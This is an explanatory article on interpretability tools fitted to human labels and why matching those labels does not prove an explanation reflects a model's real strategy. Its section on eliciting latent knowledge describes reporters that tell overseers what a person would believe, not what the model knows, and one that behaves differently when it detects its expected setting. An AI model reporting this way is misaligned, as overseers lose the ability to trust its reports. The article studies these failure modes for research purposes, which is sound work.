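# Explanation methods trained on human labels when the model does not use human strategies

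## Explanation tools that learn from human labels

An explanation tool for a neural network is a procedure, often a second, smaller trained model, that describes how the network arrives at its outputs in terms a person can follow. Such tools are in demand because of how developers build networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

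Many explanation tools learn from human labels, which are annotations written by people or by language models asked to answer as a person would. A label may be a tag on a photograph, a sentence giving the reason for a decision, or a highlighted phrase in a film review. The builder trains the tool until its output matches the labels, then applies it to the network under study, called the target model.

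Whether the resulting explanations describe the target model depends on the model's strategy, meaning the features it uses and the steps it takes to turn them into an answer. Strategy divergence occurs when the model uses a different strategy from people, which can happen even when their answers agree.

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another, called the layer's activation for that input. In an image classifier, the first layer turns pixels into an activation, each later layer works on the previous layer's activation, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Researchers can read and overwrite all of these numbers. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts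 among interventions ablation (removing a component), patching (copying an activation from one input's run into another's) and steering (pushing an activation in a chosen direction). According to the survey, recorded activations only describe which things occur together, while an intervention can give causal evidence of what the output depends on.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In a well-known small example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a linear classifier to activations from an early layer of Inception, a large image network that Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom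 of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students had seen explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

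Those explanations came from LIME, the method the paper introduced, and used no human labels. LIME perturbs the photograph, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. This is a form of grounding, which means tying an explanation's meaning or score to the target model's states or behaviour instead of to a labeller's words. The experiment is small and the flaw was deliberate, so it doesn't show how common such classifiers are. But similar flaws also arise unintentionally. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

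### Three tools for the same classifier

Suppose an analyst who does not know about the snow wants to use human labels to explain the wolf classifier. The analyst has three main options.

The first is a concept probe, a small classifier that predicts a human-labelled concept from activations. The analyst picks a concept that matters to people, say "long muzzle", and collects photographs that show it and photographs that do not. She runs them all through the target model and records the activation *h* that each one produces at some layer. The probe, in its usual linear form, computes

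ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where *w* is a vector of weights, *b* is a constant and *g* turns the result into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the error against the human tags as small as possible, and leaves the target model alone. The direction in activation space that the probe learns is the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define it geometrically, as the normal to a flat boundary that separates activations of examples with the concept from activations of examples without it. A muzzle probe might well succeed on the wolf classifier, since Inception's activations carry a great deal of information about a picture that the linear classifier on top never touches.

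A caption-style explainer is a model trained to describe another model's decision, component or activation in a sentence instead of giving a score. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach, 2016) presents an early one for a classifier of bird species. It takes in the species and visual features from the classifier, and it learns from sentences in which people described the birds. Training makes the human sentences more probable, and a second term, a discriminative loss, favours sentences specific to the species. Together they are meant to make each sentence fit both the image and the class. For a wolf photograph, such an explainer might write "this is a wolf because it has a long muzzle and narrow eyes". It would mention snow only if the annotators had mentioned it.

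More recent explainers of this kind work on language models. A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give theirs a prompt with placeholder positions, where they inject activations from the target model, followed by a question in ordinary English. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the injection adds a rescaled copy of the target model's activation to the verbalizer's own. The verbalizer learns from activations paired with written answers. Some of these answers are not human labels in the full sense. For example, one training task in *Activation Oracles* is to predict the words before or after the point where the activation was taken, so the answer comes from the text itself. Other tasks require a classification or the content of the instructions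 that the target model had received.

The third approach starts from a rationale, the part of an input, or a short text, that a person gives as the reason for an answer. For a wolf photograph, someone might draw an outline around the animal. Rationale supervision means training a model or its explanations to match such rationales. In a common form, the quantity that training makes small is a sum,

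error on the answer + λ × disagreement with the rationale

where λ sets how much the outline counts. If the second term acts on the target model itself, it penalises the classifier for relying on pixels outside the outline, and the hope is that the classifier will stop using snow. If it acts only on a separate explanation module, the classifier goes on as before and the heat map moves to the animal.

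*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic pictures of geometric shapes that a person could sort perfectly with one very simple rule. Models trained on the answers alone failed to find the rule, despite having more than enough data, and often learned wrong rules that did not work on new pictures.

With text, people usually give rationales by highlighting words. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe systems in which a selector picks words and a predictor answers from those words alone. The builder can train the selector to mimic human highlights. They argue against calling the selected words a "rationale", because the term came from highlights that people drew to justify their own annotations. Using it for a model's selection implies human intent, when the model may have chosen the words for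 quite different reasons. The term is still the usual one in the field.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

All three tools are scored during training on how closely they match what people wrote. This score does not separate plausibility from faithfulness, two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by agreement with human labels. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Their first example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. They write that plausibility dominates in this case and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

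In their second example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, even worse than an obviously bad one, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

An explanation can also be plausible and objectively correct but unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. Ambsdorf (2022) makes this point in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a thesis on models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, drawing on a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu. For example, "It has a long muzzle" may be true of the wolf in the photograph and a sound reason for calling it a wolf, but it is a false account of how the snow classifier reached its answer.

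Jacovi and Goldberg drew some strict rules from the distinction. A test of faithfulness should not involve people's judgement of how good an explanation is, because anyone who could judge that by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation. It should not use human gold labels, which bring in expectations about what the model *should* do. It also should not rely on whether explanations help users perform better. To argue against this last measure, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with its help, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

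They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both definitions and this graded view to assess a recent type of verbalizer.

### Rationalization as an open aim

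Jacovi and Goldberg also complained that most papers do not state which of the two qualities they aim for. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues, mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did state it. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed "AI rationalization", which means explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They based the idea on human conversation, in which people often lack conscious access to the reasons for what they do, make up a plausible account when pressed, and find that listeners accept it as some insight into their minds. *Rationalization* grants that a machine's rationalizations need not accurately reflect its real decision process. Ehsan and colleagues hoped to produce explanations quickly and in a form that people without technical training would find natural.

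The researchers tested the idea on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river on floating logs. The agent learned to play by trial and error, which gave it numerical estimates of how good each move was. The explanations were based on human commentary rather than on these estimates. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which yielded 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. From these, the researchers built a grammar that could generate many similar sentences, and they trained a translation network to turn a game situation and a move into a sentence. They then measured how often the network's sentences matched the rule prescribed by this grammar of human talk. On three test maps, between 69 and 80 per cent did, against 17 to 20 per cent for a baseline that always used the most common rule.

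In a second experiment, 53 adults watched three robots perform the same task identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants found the rationalizing robot the most satisfying, and one said its remarks made it possible to "get into" its mind.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the synthetic grammar and collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players, pausing the game after every move to record the player's reason. The network's input was the layout of the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. It did not include the agent's estimates of the value of each move, so the explanation depends on what happened in the game and not on how the agent chose its move. In the user studies, the moves that participants saw explained came from human players,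 so the ratings are evidence about the sentences but not about whether they match an agent's reasoning.

The same paper compared two versions of the generator. The "focused" version saw a window of seven by seven squares around the frog, which was also enough for the learning agent, and the "complete" version saw the whole board. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 participants chose the complete version and 15 chose the focused one. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, say they had expected the complete version to draw on information that the agent's algorithm does not consider. People therefore placed more confidence in the explanations that could differ more from the agent's own decision process. The focused version is a little closer to the agent because they share the same window, but two players can look at the same squares and decide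 by different steps.

None of this refutes the work on its own terms. It aimed to produce explanations that non-experts would find satisfying and easy to follow, and it succeeded. It also recommended supplementing them where someone needs a deeper account. The same researchers also came to worry about trust. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes unintended harmful effects of explanations, and its main case is a robot that displayed its raw value estimates without saying what they were. People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. The numbers really did come from the agent, so even an explanation with a genuine source can mislead readers who do not know what it means.

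### When a language model writes the labels

Collecting thousands of explanations from people is slow, so builders of verbalizers have turned to language models for the labels. Barez and colleagues describe one method for training a verbalizer this way, called LatentQA. A commercial language model writes an instruction, for instance that the next reply should evoke "triumphant hubris", along with a question and answer about the behaviour the instruction should produce. The target model reads the instruction, the researchers record an activation, and the verbalizer learns to give the prepared answer when it receives that activation. The language model that wrote the answer never had access to the activation, so the answer depends on the instruction and on how a competent reader would interpret it. If the target model represents the instruction in a way no reader would expect, the label will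 not reflect that.

Imitating people more accurately does not solve this problem. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains language models to reproduce individual annotators' labels and explanations, using the differences between annotators on the same input to teach the model each annotator's style. If this succeeds, it would produce cheap labels that match particular people more closely. But the labels would still record how those people would answer, and would be produced without using how a different target model reaches its answer.

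Researchers also rely on human reasons when they use labels to grade explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, finds that methods that compare explanations with annotated reasons treat an accurate prediction as a sign that the model followed the intended rationale. The wolf classifier was right on eight of ten photographs, but it relied on snow for all ten. Fitting or grading an explanation with human labels assumes that when the target model gives the answer a person would give, it used the features and steps that the person would name.

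## What agreement with human labels can and cannot show

An explainer that scores well against human labels has learned to predict what people would write. It may also have learned something about the target model, depending on what its training rewards.

### The training objective

Let *x* be an input, *h(x)* the activation that the target model produces for it, and *y(x)* the label that a person gives it. The builder looks for the explainer *g* that minimises the expected loss

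E[ loss( g(h(x)), y(x) ) ]

where E stands for the average over inputs and the loss is larger the further the explanation is from the label. The target model enters this expression only through *h(x)*. The answer it goes on to give does not appear, and neither do the steps that lead from *h(x)* to that answer.

Suppose a model is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activation. An explainer can then in principle recover the input *x* from its activation *h(x)* and output *q(x)*, the best possible prediction of the human label from the input. No explainer can do better, because the model computes the activation from the input alone. The best explainer for any injective model therefore outputs *q(x)*, so two such models receive the same explanation for every input and the same score, even if they reach their answers in entirely different ways.

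The argument does not require full injectivity. If the labels depend only on the length of an animal's snout, the activations only have to retain that length. Giving the explainer the model's answer as an extra input does not help, since the answer is also computed from *x*. If annotators justify whatever answer the model gave, the labels for two models can differ only on inputs where the models' answers differ.

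*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for probes on language models. It measures what a probe can find as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(T; S) is the information that a sentence S carries about a grammatical label T, and I(T; R) is the information that the model's activations R carry about the same label. Processing the sentence cannot add information about the label, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If the sentence can be reconstructed from the activations, I(T; S) is also at most I(T; R), so the two are equal. The paper concludes that a perfect probe gives insight into language but none into the activations.

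### A fictional example with 1,000 photographs

A dataset contains photographs of 500 wolves and 500 huskies. The background is snow for 95 per cent of the wolves and 5 per cent of the huskies, and grass for the rest. Every wolf has a long snout and every husky a short one. One model classifies the animals by snout length. Another classifies them by the snow, although its activations also encode snout length. Annotators look at the animals and write "long snout" or "short snout". A developer then trains a separate explainer on each model's activations.

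| Photographs | Number | Snout model's answer | Snow model's answer | Human label, and both explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 475 | wolf | wolf | long snout |
| Wolf on grass | 25 | wolf | husky | long snout |
| Husky on grass | 475 | husky | husky | short snout |
| Husky on snow | 25 | husky | wolf | short snout |

Both explainers match the annotators on all 1,000 photographs, although every explanation is faithful for the snout model and none is for the snow model. The snow model is slightly less accurate, with 950 correct answers, but a model that used snouts and misjudged a few could score the same.

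The two strategies give different answers only on the 50 photographs that break the correlation, and even there, comparing the explanations with human labels does not reveal the difference. When the snow model classifies a wolf on grass as a husky, its explainer still outputs "long snout", which matches the annotator's label. Comparing the explanation with the model's answer reveals the mismatch. If "long snout" implies "wolf" and "short snout" implies "husky", the explanations predict the snout model's answer on all 50 photographs and the snow model's answer on none.

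An evaluator can easily miss this. Someone who checks 20 photographs at random has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 50. Grading explanations only for photographs the model got right excludes all 50 for the snow model.

### How much of the input activations retain

Pimentel and colleagues' argument assumes that different sentences produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final activations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights so thin that random starting weights have zero probability of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by constructing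 weights that give the two prompts different activations. They also showed that training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the thin set.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt by going through the positions in order and trying candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) at each one until one reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small. But information can be present and still be hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

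Nikolaou and colleagues left vision transformers as an open problem, so the evidence for image models comes from experiments. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In one comparison, an ordinarily trained AlexNet, an early image network, classified 41.2 per cent of them by texture and 17.5 per cent by shape. Yet a linear classifier could identify the shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9 per cent accuracy (chance is 6.25 per cent), and the texture with only 65.6 per cent. People mostly go by shape, so an explanation method trained on human shape labels would score well on a network that mostly classifies by texture.

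Training does remove some of the information a network does not need. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to sort synthetic pictures by shape, texture or colour. The features a network did not need became harder to read than before training, though accuracy stayed above chance. In the texture study, shape also became harder to read in AlexNet's last layers. An explainer fitted to a late layer may therefore score poorly if the model does not use the labelled concept. A low score can be a useful warning, but it is ambiguous. *Unifying VXAI* points out that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

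### Human simulators and direct translators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the same problem for a model that may know more than its labellers. In its example, a vault protects a diamond, and a model called the predictor receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent tampering that the footage does not show.

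The builders therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is into an answer.
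- A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe.

A direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, give the same answers and have the same loss on training cases that people label correctly. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

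This is harder to fix than the wolf example because nobody can write a correct label for the cases where the vault's two reporters disagree. With the wolves, someone can collect more pictures of wolves on grass and see how the classifier labels them.

Christiano and colleagues consider possible remedies and look for a counterexample to each. One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the outcome. That person knows what really happened, so a reporter that simulates the observers would get some labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick a human operator could think of, would fit the data and still miss tricks that no human knows.

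Other remedies penalise the human simulator for how it produces its answers. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which does not need to contain a model of human reasoning. However, translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, and could end up more complex than simulating a person. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a penalty on computing time as more promising, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but not as sufficient either.

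Another proposal is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor's internal state, while a human simulator needs only the footage. A counterexample is a reporter that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor, then simulates a person if it is and gives nonsense if it is not.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the footage. So an explanation can depend on the activations without describing what they represent.

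These counterexamples show that training on human answers does not guarantee a direct translator, but not that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce, and they consider it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution. They also assume a simplified predictor and deliberately look for the worst case.

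### Untrained networks as a baseline

If an explainer can succeed regardless of how the model uses its activations, it may also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks, including probes, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

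They propose a test. The analyst fits the explainer to the trained network and records its score, then randomises the weights *B* times and fits the same kind of explainer to each random network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small value means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

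Méloux and colleagues applied the test to Google's language model BERT, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

They also probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. Here they randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers accounted for clearly more.

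Such results occur because random layers scramble an input without erasing it. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another set of pictures, they read shape and texture with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. But random networks do not pass every test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in three language models. With random weights, none of the 175 candidate features met the required standard in two of the models, and 11 did in the third.

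If a probe beats the random-network baseline, training has made the concept easier to read. This does not show that the explanation is faithful, because the model may still not use the concept, as could happen with a muzzle probe on the snow classifier. A probe that fails to beat the baseline does not show that the concept is absent or unused either. Méloux and colleagues note that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word embeddings, where a trained model could use it. They call the correction of such false positives "a very low bar".

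Their larger proposal is to treat explanations as statistical hypotheses. The analyst states which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which rival explanations are possible, and how to measure error. If several explanations fit equally well, the analyst reports all of them. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A or only B predicts every output correctly. But forcing either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the output depends on both.

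*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, also calls for explanations that predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour. In the fictional example, if the model uses snouts, it should label a wolf on grass "wolf", but if it uses snow, it should label it "husky". Testing the model on one such photograph would help the analyst decide between these hypotheses more than hundreds of matching labels would.

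### Simple probes

One reply is that the argument assumes an unrealistically powerful explainer. A linear probe cannot reconstruct a photograph and then look for the snout. If the probe detects the snout, the target model must already have done most of the computation needed to detect it.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the usual preference for simple probes. They argue that the most accurate probe, however complex, is best for measuring how much information the activations contain. They accept that simple probes can be defended as a test of whether information is easy to extract, and therefore easy for later parts of the model to use. But they add that nobody had rigorously defined "easy to extract", and that counting a probe's layers is too crude a measure.

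Even on this defence, a simple probe shows only that the model *could* easily use the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe's score depends on the model needing the concept. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and others only from pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained small probes to tell past from present tense. For one type of network, the probes reached 82.9 per cent after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after past-tense training, against 50 per cent for guessing. They repeated the test with the grammatical number of subjects and of objects. The gap between the two kinds of training stayed below three percentage points for all three properties in all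 four types of network.

Much of the information the probes found came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the embeddings started from random values instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

Their probes had one hidden layer, so they were small but not linear. The texture study and the experiments on untrained image networks used linear classifiers, which also found features that the network did not use. Keeping a probe simple therefore prevents it from computing the concept by itself, but does not show whether the model uses the concept. Verbalizers lack this safeguard, because a language model may be able to guess a likely answer without the activation.

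### Held-out data

Builders normally test an explainer on held-out data, which are examples not used to train it. They can then detect an explainer that has only memorised its labels. But held-out photographs from the same collection have the same proportion of wolves on snow, and the test still compares the explanation with a human label. In the fictional example, the snow model's explainer would get a perfect score on any number of new photographs.

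Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to underspecification, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well. Hermann and Lampinen showed how a network can favour one feature when its training data support two equally. They built pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the category perfectly. After training, colour could be read from AlexNet almost perfectly, and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the category, shape was easier to read than texture. In each case the favoured feature was the one that had been easier to read before training. A person labelling the shape-and-colour pictures might well describe the categories by shape, and new pictures with the same pairing of shape and colour would not contradict that description.

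Held-out data can expose a mismatch only if it includes new examples that break the correlation and the evaluator checks explanations against the model's answers rather than the human labels.

### Convergence on human concepts

A more ambitious reply is that capable models will come to share human concepts, because those concepts describe real and useful structure in the world. If the best way to recognise wolves is by their anatomy, a good enough model will use anatomy, and a human description of its method will be accurate.

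Among 16 high-performing image models in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias*, the more accurate ones also relied more on shape, as people do. But the same study found that changes to the training pictures that made a network rely more on shape often lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system relied on shape no more than the rest. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that making models larger does not reliably improve how well their heat maps pick out the right part of a picture, though the heat maps themselves could be at fault.

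A model may not adopt a useful concept. Hermann and Lampinen found cases where a network suppressed a highly predictive feature in favour of a less predictive one that was easier to compute. Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility that a very capable model could instead find concepts that predict better than human ones and have no simple translation. They think language models may mostly use human concepts, and that models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

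A model can also share human concepts without sharing the human strategy. The snow model in the fictional example represents snouts, snow and wolves just as a person might, but still bases its decisions on the snow. Convergence on human concepts would support an explanation fitted to human labels only if the model also used those concepts for the same decisions as people do. A particular model may do this on a particular task, but agreement with the labels cannot establish it, because a model with a different strategy can produce the same agreement.

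## Comparing the behaviour of models and people to see whether they use the same strategy

An analyst can look for differences in strategy between the target model and people before fitting any explanation tool, by giving both the same inputs and comparing their responses. Most of these tests don't need the model's activations, so they also work on commercial models whose internals are secret. The analyst can start by comparing mistakes on existing data, which requires only the answers. If the mistakes differ, the analyst can design inputs on which two particular strategies lead to different answers. Comparing the parts of an image that people and the model rely on comes last, because identifying those parts requires an extra method.

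### Error consistency

Two systems that use the same features and the same steps should get the same inputs wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. A person and a model classify the same inputs, and the analyst marks each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers agree often by chance alone, so the measure also needs the agreement expected from two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

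c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 1 means the two always succeed and fail together, and 0 means they do so no more often than expected by chance.

If a person classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a model classifies 80 correctly, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they agree on 80 pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Both then fail on 5 pictures, whereas independent observers with the same accuracies would both fail on 2 on average. The unequal accuracies also limit κ. Even if the model failed on all ten pictures that the person got wrong, it would make ten further mistakes, and κ would be about 0.62.

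Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image networks. On 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, κ averaged 0.331 between people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a similar κ with people (0.066) but a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50. The two networks made largely the same mistakes, which had little in common with people's.

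A high κ does not show that a model and a person use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort any list into the same order by different steps. Shared mistakes can also come from the inputs. A wolf half hidden behind a tree is hard to recognise by either its snout or its fur, so a person and a model that rely on different features may both get it wrong. A κ near 0 is more informative, because similar strategies should produce similar errors, but other things can also lower κ.

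### Accuracy, noise and eyesight

κ can be 0 because one of the two observers makes no mistakes, whichever strategies they use. In the fictional example of 1,000 wolves and huskies, if the person reads every snout correctly, κ is 0 for the snow model and would also be 0 for a model that went by snouts and misjudged a few. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of two observers is perfect, regardless of the other's accuracy.

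Counting shared errors is no better. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) measured how much people's and models' errors overlapped. The models also made errors on most of the pictures that people got wrong, but the overlap looked low, largely because people made far fewer mistakes.

Klein and colleagues show that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the probability that one copies the other's result, assuming it answers independently the rest of the time. With 400 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for κ can span 0.2, roughly the gap that earlier work had reported between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75 per cent. When they re-analysed earlier data on 52 image models, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but many of the differences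 between models were within the noise.

Limits of human perception can also lower κ. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open image classifier, on pictures that people had seen for a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in fine detail. When they blurred the pictures for the model only, without changing its weights, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to the human average of 72 per cent. Part of the original difference between the model and people therefore came from detail that the model could use but people could not see.

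On sharp pictures this is still a difference in strategy, since the model uses features that people in the experiment did not. The finding does not apply directly to the people who label data for explanation tools, because they can study a picture for as long as they like. Showing the pictures for longer would not give a cleaner test. As Wolff and colleagues note, people then make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those come from lapses of attention or slips in responding.

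### The errors of recent models

A few recent models match people's errors on at least one task, but most do not. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those ten people had given in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the average κ between two people.

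| Observer | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.821 | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |

Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and about as accurate, but its errors were less like people's. The test used only eighty pictures, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. κ also varied widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81.

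Matching people on silhouettes did not carry over to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also showed the models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ on silhouettes, agreed with people's usual choice 40.4 per cent of the time. A model that always named the same position would have scored 39 per cent.

Results on distorted photographs are less favourable. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45 on a new set of distortions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lowered human accuracy. At the most severe level, people were guessing and did not agree reliably even with each other, so a low κ there is weak evidence about a model. At the two milder levels, models trained on both images and text were the most consistently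 similar to people, but no model came close to the consistency between people. Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models chose the same *wrong* category when both were wrong. On moderately distorted pictures, several models came close to the human level on this measure.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with language-model agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro each answered about 82 per cent correctly, but agreement between them was low (κ = 0.24). On 107 questions, only one of them was correct. When only the person failed, the cause was usually poor comprehension (64 per cent). When only the model failed, it was as likely to have missed the right passage as to have misunderstood it (43 per cent each). This breakdown is more informative than κ because it shows at which step the two diverged.

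*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found more similarity on 160 problems that require inferring the best explanation for some facts. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.668 with the share of people who did. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people were right 48.7 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. This does not contradict the result on documents, because averaging over many models and people removes individual quirks and leaves the difficulty of the problem, which may affect any strategy.

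*CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychology experiments. The models often showed the same overall effects as people but made different errors, and larger models were not consistently more human-like. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared vision-language models with people of different ability levels, many of them children. In mathematics and sentence understanding, the larger models answered more like the more able participants, and the smallest models answered more like the less able ones. Whether a model's errors resemble human errors can therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

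### Images with conflicting cues

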